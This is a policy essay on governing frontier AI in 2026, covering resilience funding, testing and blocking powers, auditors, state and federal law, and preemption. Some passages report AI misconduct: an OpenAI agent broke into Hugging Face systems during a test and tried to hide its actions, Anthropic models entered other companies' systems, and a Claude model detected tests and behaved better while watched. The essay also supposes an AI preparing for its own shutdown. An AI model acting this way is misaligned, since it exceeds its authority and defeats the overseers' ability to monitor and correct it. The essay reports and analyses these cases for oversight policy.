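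OpenAI's $1 billion offer is less generous than it sounds. It consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*, and OpenAI sets the value of the credits. If providing $100 worth of service cost OpenAI $40, the $1 billion would cost it $400 million. OpenAI announced the programme on the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it places in its highest category of cyber risk. It has since offered government defenders the same kind of tools at half the commercial price, so taxpayers still pay OpenAI for protection against a danger that its models contribute to.

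Credits also don't provide staff to act on the results. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that infrastructure operators have long lacked the people, time and budget for cyber defence. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If they shared the entire $1 billion equally, each would get $20,000 worth of help, which would be useful for a first check of their systems but would not pay an engineer for a year.

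The OpenAI Foundation can give cash. Its 26% stake in OpenAI was worth around $130 billion in March, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), though it gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024. Zaremba writes that it is finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. It expects to spend over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, and eventually $25 billion on resilience and health. The $130 million would replace less than a fifth of the larger reported cut to CISA. Because the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, it has more to spend on defences when OpenAI does well, even though OpenAI is part of what it is defending against.

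### Attackers adapt too

Defences that rely on recognising a threat can fail when attackers disguise it. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that the DNA looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught an average of 97% of those most likely to work. The makers had the researchers' warning to act on, which an attacker would not have given them, and an attacker would need only one of the 3% that the software still missed.

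Physical barriers are harder to get past than vaccines, because a filter can still catch an airborne virus that someone has redesigned to evade a vaccine. This is a reason to fund clean air and respirators, which also work before anyone has identified the virus. But they don't help people who are already ill, so they can't replace research on medicines.

A cyberattacker needs to find only one flaw, so defenders have to worry about all of them. But a programmer can repair a flaw once for everyone who uses the software. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could stay ahead by using the best models to repair flaws before widely available models can exploit them. This could work well for a web browser that updates itself overnight, but it is less promising for a hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. Attackers will presumably turn to such machines as easier targets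 disappear.

Better defences may also encourage people to take more risks. Bernardi and colleagues say one benefit of adaptation is that it could make publishing open-weight models safer. That is reasonable if the defences work, but a government can't be sure that they do until somebody attacks. A government that allows the release of a dangerous model because it has stockpiled respirators can't recall the model if the respirators turn out to be faulty.

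### When the threat is the AI system itself

Resilience measures help least against an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic suggests research on detecting such systems and on infrastructure to contain them or shut them down. Ordinary cyber defences would help somewhat, because an escaped system needs computers to run on and may have to break into them. The Straits Times reports that during a test in July, an OpenAI agent breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide its actions.

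However, an AI system that was better at hacking than the defenders could find flaws they had missed. Many of the proposed cyber defences are themselves AI tools, which might share the fault that made the attacking system dangerous. Unlike a virus, an AI system could also prepare for plans to shut it down if it could read them.

People could also lose control gradually, by handing over decisions because AI makes them faster or more cheaply. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could restrict automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, require a person to approve important decisions, and remove AI systems from positions in which they do harm. These measures work only while people can still do the job. A bank that has dismissed all its loan officers can't easily return lending decisions to people, so governments would have to impose the restrictions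 early.

Public work on this problem is at a basic stage. In another of the 14 projects funded by OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology is trying to define uncontrolled self-improvement by an AI system, the signs that would reveal it, and when companies should alert the government. The 14 grants average about $71,000 in cash. Until someone develops better defences, protection against a runaway system depends mainly on what its developer does before the system can escape.

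## Powers to test and block the most capable models

In most countries, an AI company tests its own models and decides for itself when to release them. Governments could require the company to publish what it knows about a model, let outside evaluators test it, obey an order to hold it back, or get a licence before training it.

| Strength of oversight | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
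| Disclosure | Careless practices that a company would be embarrassed to admit | A release by a company that can live with criticism |
| Outside evaluation | Honest mistakes and misleading safety claims | A release that the evaluators advise against |
| Power to block a release | Public use of a model known to be dangerous | Theft of the model, or accidents inside the company |
| Licensing before training | The creation of a model that officials expect to be dangerous | Dangers that nobody foresaw, and training in secret or abroad |

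Suppose a company trains a model that could help extortionists break into a hospital. A disclosure law would require the company to publish its test results, but these would help the hospital prepare only if the company was candid. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California law while keeping a different one "for real".

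Outside evaluators could find dangers in a model that the company had missed or played down, but they could only advise against releasing it. An agency with blocking power could forbid the release, but a thief could still copy the model from the company's servers, and the company's own staff could still use it. A licensing agency could refuse permission to train the model, which would leave nothing to steal. However, it would have to judge the model before it existed, knowing only how much computing power the company planned to use, how good its security was and how it had behaved before.

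### The duties Anthropic proposes

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* combines disclosure with outside evaluation and offers several ways to block a release. It focuses on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

Each developer would publish a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it, and certify every year that the company had followed it. When it released a much more capable model, or one with much weaker safeguards, it would publish a "system card" describing its tests and their results. Every six months it would also publish a risk report on all the models it offers to the public and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The company could black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but someone reading the public version should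 still be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything.

Within six months of the law passing, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the most capable models, and state in a published review whether the redactions were justified.

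Developers would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the government. Anthropic uses this term for theft of a model's parameters or malicious tampering with them, catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and raises the risk of catastrophe. A 15-day deadline may be short enough for learning from an accident, but it is far too long for an emergency. An outbreak that doubled every four days would grow more than 13-fold in that time.

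Companies that skipped evaluations or failed to report incidents would face fines that rose with their worldwide revenue and each repeat violation. The law would also protect employees who reported dangers to the authorities.

### Three imagined developers

The rules would apply to a company that trains models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

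| Imagined developer | Computing used in training | AI revenue per year | AI research spending per year | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes |
| Start-up using the same computing | 2 × 10²⁶ | $30 million | $500 million | No |
| Drug company with a specialised biology model | 10²⁴ | $600 million | $1.2 billion | No |

The start-up's model could be just as dangerous as the large laboratory's. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of its top speed, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. At $2 per chip per hour, 10²⁵ calculations cost about $14 million, and the start-up's training run would cost about $280 million. The start-up could therefore use 20 times the computing threshold, stay well below the spending threshold, and publish its model without filing a report.

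Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Such a threshold could also cover the drug company, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the rules applied to it.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds partly answer this charge because they are meant to spare small companies, but it still has some force. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but only 0.1% of the revenue of a laboratory earning $20 billion. The burden on a growing challenger would be heaviest just as it crossed the threshold. Start-ups also dispute that revenue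 thresholds free them from higher compliance costs, according to Lawfare. A fairer rule might require a short set of dangerous-capability tests from anyone who passes the computing threshold, and require reports and outside reviews only from large companies.

### When an agency could step in

Anthropic lists four grounds on which an agency could act:

- The company has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
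- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or bar the company from releasing further covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could make the company restrict a model already in use.

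Most of this would happen after a release. The company would write the system card itself, and the independent review might not appear until after the next six-monthly risk report. Extortionists could have the model for months before the agency had grounds to act, and if the company had published the parameters, no order could recall them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei wrote, describes a stronger system of mandatory third-party testing, with releases "blocked or reversed" if a model falls short. A law would have to clearly require the third-party test before release.

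The power to block models could also be abused for political ends. A president could use it to punish a company whose chatbot had embarrassed him, or to delay a donor's competitor. Anthropic suggests several limits. The agency might have to go to court instead of imposing penalties itself. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could challenge its decisions quickly. It might also be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk.

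The last limit would stop officials from inventing a danger, but it could also stop them from responding to a real one. If intelligence officers learned that terrorists were using a model in which the evaluator had found nothing wrong, the agency would have no grounds to intervene. It would be better if the agency could order a short pause on its own evidence, with the pause lapsing unless a judge upheld it. Anthropic considers something similar for imminent catastrophes.

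Politicians can also interfere with a model's release without a law that lets the government block it. The US government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026, although Congress had set no grounds for holding back a model. A statute that listed the permitted reasons would give a company a basis for challenging a delay.

### Examiners who cannot say no

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the government to test the most capable models before public release, but would not let it block their release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run these tests once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend changes, but the company would make the final decision. The company would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

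If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked people or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. Suppose five companies each release four models a year and CAISI can finish only 15 evaluations. Five models would reach the public unexamined, and they might include the most dangerous ones. In a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) suggests extending the deadline in such cases. Khan works at the Institute for Security and Technology, which also receives money from OpenAI.

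OpenAI wants to avoid a "single institutional gatekeeper", and Khan agrees that this is a legitimate aim. She thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits could be enough for most risks. They are not enough for the worst ones, because damages awarded after a biological attack would not undo it. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate, though a company with few government customers could ignore it.

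OpenAI's other main check is a yearly audit, for which each large developer would hire an outside auditor to confirm that it had followed its own safety framework. An auditor could therefore approve a company that had followed a weak framework.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a compulsory testing programme in September 2025. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy would evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company that released one without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The large laboratory in the table takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine might not deter it. The bill has no revenue threshold, so it would also cover the start-up. Companies would have to take part in the programme to release a model, but the model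 would not have to meet any standard. The department would use what it learned to draft permanent rules for Congress.

### Accidents that happen before a release

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's models had also entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported, and Anthropic later disclosed another case.

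In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites the OpenAI incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors as his two reasons for slowing down AI development. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. That is a guess about future systems, and the incidents are better evidence for the narrower conclusion that developers cannot always contain the models they are testing.

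A power to block releases would not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened during the companies' own tests. Anthropic's June framework might not have required developers to report them. Nobody was injured and the damage was small, so a break-in would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Congress could require developers to report every case in which a model enters an outside system without permission.

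Amodei has since proposed rules that would apply earlier. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent experts would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
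- Evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

These rules are close to licensing, since a company that did not meet a threshold could not proceed. Amodei added on social media that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

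Hawley and Blumenthal went further in 2023, when they published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of advanced models. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". To work, a ban would also need a test that lets officials recognise superintelligence before anyone builds it. They could instead limit the computing used in training, which is easier to measure, but that would also stop projects that posed no danger.

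American legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, although the White House might resist it, as Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

### What air regulators can measure

Anthropic compares the regulator it wants with the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly. Air regulators work with physical quantities and fixed standards. The structure of a large passenger jet must survive for at least three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Everyone must be able to leave a full cabin within 90 seconds using half the exits. The manufacturer must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

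AI evaluators have few standards like these. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress towards improving themselves. Tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly does things its developers don't want, have attracted particular criticism. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK AI Security Institute complained in July 2025 that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. Tests of hacking skill are more concrete because they can check whether a model got into the target system.

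Even a well-designed test cannot rule out rare failures. If a model behaves safely in 1,000 independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. For a model that people use a million times a day, this allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion in this way would take about three billion trials with no failures. Aircraft makers avoid this problem by calculating the risk from the known failure rates of individual parts, but no one can yet break an AI model down into parts like that.

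These calculations also assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the output of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed that it had detected the test about 13% of the time, and the model generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness, bad behaviour increased in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as earlier versions.

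The tests are too weak for a pass to prove that a model is safe. But that isn't a strong reason to let companies release models untested, because a test can reveal a danger even when it can't rule one out. Anthropic suggests starting with lighter enforcement and reconsidering as evaluation improves. Amodei also thinks future systems could be less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials, and so need stricter rules.

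Good standards can also fail if companies do too much of the checking themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### Choosing an evaluator and letting it in

A company that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose there are five honest evaluators, and each has an independent 30% chance of missing a particular flaw. If the company picks one at random, the chance of a clean report is 30%. If it can privately consult all five and hire whichever finds the least, the chance rises to 83%.

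To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on the rigour of their work and assign the best ones to companies at random, at least when the stakes are high. An industry fund could pay them, so that none depended on a single developer. These protections are sensible, but they need qualified evaluators, and Khan says there are hardly any. She adds that government staff might be able to do the work themselves, since there are only about five frontier developers.

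Amodei pledged in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Altman wrote that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had followed through by giving six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal tools.

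The METR team can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on removing information in a few narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, carries out limited reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Even the METR team generally cannot see customer data, confidential legal advice or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

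The security specialist Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. thezvi praises the pledge but thinks the companies have not given the full access they promised.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners have legal powers, however, while METR can warn the public but can't order Anthropic to stop training a model. Even with legal powers, examiners can still fail. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in 2023. METR's main advantage over an evaluator who sees only finished models is that it can watch training and testing, which is when the 2026 break-ins took place.

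### Competitors abroad

Strict American rules could help foreign developers catch up. Amodei gives this as one reason not to pause AI development, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He supports limiting exports of advanced chips to slow those states down, and argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

How much a rule would shrink that lead depends on what it delays. Two-week tests run while a company prepares its launch would shrink it very little. A 90-day wait before each model could help build the next would be about as long as the average gap Epoch measured in 2025 between the best closed and open-weight models. If each wait held up development for the full 90 days, the delay would total about a year over four generations of models. A permanent ban would eliminate the whole lead unless other countries joined it.

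American rules would also have little effect on foreign models. An agency could fine a foreign company that did business in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading a free model published elsewhere. OpenAI's proposed restriction on unevaluated systems would keep such a model off federal computers, but everyone else could still use it.

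## Who should hold oversight power

Suppose an AI company that earns $20 billion a year starts selling access to a new model. A month later, outside researchers show that the model can break into hospital records. The company says they are exaggerating and refuses to withdraw it. Because the model runs only on the company's own servers, anyone with the authority to shut it down could end the danger in an afternoon. Five kinds of body could hold that authority.

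| Who holds the power | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company, bound by its own promises | Weak, because it would lose the revenue | The best available | Minutes | Complete over its own model, none over a rival's |
| Licensed private auditors | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Good, but few people have it | Weeks | None, unless a law or a customer acts on their verdict |
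| A state government | Separate from Washington, but open to lobbying by local employers | Thin | Months, if it has to go to court | Mostly fines so far |
| A national agency | Open to pressure from the president | Good, if it can pay for it | Hours to months | The strongest, if the legislature grants it |
| An international body | Hard for one company to capture | Borrowed from its members | Usually slow | Whatever its member governments grant |

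### When the company judges itself

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the team and the auditor.

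In the imagined case, that committee could press for the model's withdrawal. But directors who defy a company's management may lose their seats. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

If the committee sides with management, the researchers have nobody to appeal to. The Accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Nothing published by early October gave the Super Intelligence Force a role in enforcing it. Trump announced the Force, a group of senior officials led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, five days after the Accord was signed. The group's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027.

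A developer knows its model best and can switch it off fastest, so its promises are useful as long as it wants to keep them. But a company that withdraws a model alone may lose its customers to a rival. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could help them act together, but Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A law that bound every company would largely remove both problems.

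### Auditors and the people who pay them

Relying on auditors who depend on their clients for income can be risky. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through fees.

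AI auditing is starting to come under similar supervision. California enacted laws in the autumn of 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. The legislature had been considering two approaches. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. The original draft of SB 813 went further. It would have had the state approve private bodies to certify models, and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

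That defence would give an auditor real influence over the imagined company. If the auditor cancelled the certificate, the company would lose its defence against the hospitals' lawsuits, and its insurers might insist that it withdraw the model. Without such a law, an auditor can only publish its objections or resign. But the defence would also make it harder for a hospital to win compensation if a lenient auditor had certified the model.

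Utah's legislators are considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Anthropic suggests licensing evaluators and possibly making their staff wait before taking jobs with developers. A waiting period would make auditors less eager to please a future employer, but it might also discourage some of the few qualified people from becoming auditors.

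### States can fine but rarely stop

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year must publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

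New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has added safety audits through SB 315.

Neither California's law nor New York's lets officials order a model off the market. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version of the act left out the ban.

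If the imagined company had promised in its framework to withdraw a model like this one, California could fine it for breaking the promise. The maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of the company's revenue, and the company could have avoided it by writing a vaguer framework. A state attorney general might ask a court for an injunction under general consumer-protection law, but would first have to persuade a judge who may know little about AI. California's incident reports go to officials who are better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes.

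States do have the advantage of having acted, and AI companies can't easily leave California, where many of them are based and nearly 40 million people live.

### What Washington has done without a statute

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, the toughest action an American government has taken against a released model. Anthropic said this export-control directive effectively forced it to switch off both models for every customer, which it did that day, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

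A national government can therefore force a withdrawal within hours. But the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of one way around Fable 5's safeguards, and considered this workaround too narrow to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company had also filed two lawsuits accusing the government of retaliating against it for restricting military uses of its models. Whether or not the directive was retaliation, Anthropic had no published standard to judge it by. A statute could have provided that standard by listing the permitted grounds for such a directive.

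The directive is also a poor fit for the imagined case, because a company that could check its users' nationality might comply while still serving Americans, including an American extortionist.

Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that relies on cooperation instead. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or approval.

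The imagined company could have declined the invitation, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. It adds that collecting sensitive details of many models on federal systems would create a target for attackers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it in September.

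The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. This is a sensible way to check secret tests, though the government would still fund its own checkers.

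China's government has more formal power. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessments cover political content as well as safety, which shows how a government can use the same power for censorship.

### What $10 million a year buys

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

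If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Placing six people inside each of five frontier developers, as the evaluator METR has done at Anthropic, would take 30 of the 40. Federal rules cap most salaries at just under $200,000, while leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much. Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete for this talent. A levy on AI companies could enlarge CAISSI's budget, but Congress would also have to let it pay higher salaries.

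The centre also lacks stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute is now filling in. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some observers think the move could bring CAISSI more influence and money, while critics fear that the White House will soften CAISSI's findings. Both could happen, and as long as CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed its conclusions.

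Private partners can supply some of the missing expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test that CAISSI worked on with the company Scale AI, made up of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tried it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. But Scale may have a conflict of interest, because Meta bought 49% of it in 2025 and CAISSI might have to judge Meta's models.

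The UK AI Security Institute has much more money but no statutory power. Its researchers could convincingly demonstrate the attack on hospital records and warn the hospitals, but the company could still ignore the researchers' advice or refuse to show them the model.

### Beyond one country

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. No American state has done the equivalent. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangers. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model for testing, and under Article 93 it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The fine for refusing is up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The imagined company could be fined up to $600 million, or 11 days' revenue.

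Even then, the order would apply only in the European Union. The company could withdraw the model there and keep selling it in the United States, and the extortionists could use it from Ohio to attack a German hospital. The Commission may also be slow. It opened a case against the social network X under a different law in December 2023 and took two years to impose its first fine.

A worldwide inspectorate would cover more countries, but it would still depend on governments to act on its findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report violations to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. The United States and China, home to most leading AI developers, can each veto a binding Security Council measure.

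The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. In September 2026, Axios reported plans for talks and a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). A warning about the imagined model could reach Chinese hospitals through such a channel, but Beijing would not gain any right to inspect the company or make it withdraw the model.

### One national rule or fifty

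Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The dispute over it matters because, as the table shows, the only American penalties specific to the oversight of AI developers come from the states.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they can demand | Largest penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Company staff, directors and hired auditors | Nothing enforceable | None | 29 September 2026 |
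| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other federal agencies | Nothing, but developers can offer access | None | 2 June 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | A public safety framework and incident reports | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | A public safety framework and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
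| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Documents, access for testing, and withdrawal | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | 2 August 2026 for enforcement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own researchers | Nothing, but developers can offer access | None | November 2023 |

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard for AI. It counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group estimates that preempting state laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. It expects $561 billion of this to come from tax revenue due to faster AI adoption, so the estimate rests largely on the assumption that state laws are slowing adoption.

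Some state rules do conflict. At the panel Keith covered, the group's president, Matt Schruers, described laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. Laws on the most serious risks conflict much less. A developer that reported every incident within 24 hours would meet both California's and New York's deadlines, and small companies are largely exempt.

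A better argument for a national rule is that a model released in California reaches Ohio the same day, but people in Ohio cannot vote for California's legislators. One national agency could also hire specialists whom 50 states could not each afford.

Opponents reply that a weak national law could remove the only binding rules. Anthropic says Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts measures at least as strong as the strongest in Anthropic's framework. Even then, the federal law would displace state rules only on the functions it covers, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company that obeyed the federal rules could still be sued under state law.

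OpenAI, through Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, but mandatory rules can still be weak. Under OpenAI's detailed plan, a company could publish the findings of a compulsory government test, explain why it disagreed with them and continue selling.

Salvaggio concedes that OpenAI may have opposed California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, mainly because it did not want a state making the rules. If so, the company could show this by supporting a strong federal law.

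### A national minimum

Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states exceed it. The FRONTIER Act is a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its original version would instead have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. States could still have protected minors and enforced their general laws.

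In November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would displace only weaker state laws. Courts might struggle to decide which laws are weaker. For example, the federal rule might give developers 15 days to report any break-in by a model, while a state's rule might give them three days but cover only break-ins that injured someone.

A minimum standard is still the safer choice while nobody knows how strong the federal rule will be. If Congress sets it too low, states can pass stricter rules. Companies would have to follow more than one set of rules, but the largest ones can afford that.

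### Congress and the courts

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to limit these laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

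The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the question. The center says the new version drops many of the safety and testing requirements.

Federal pressure can also stop a state law before it passes. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

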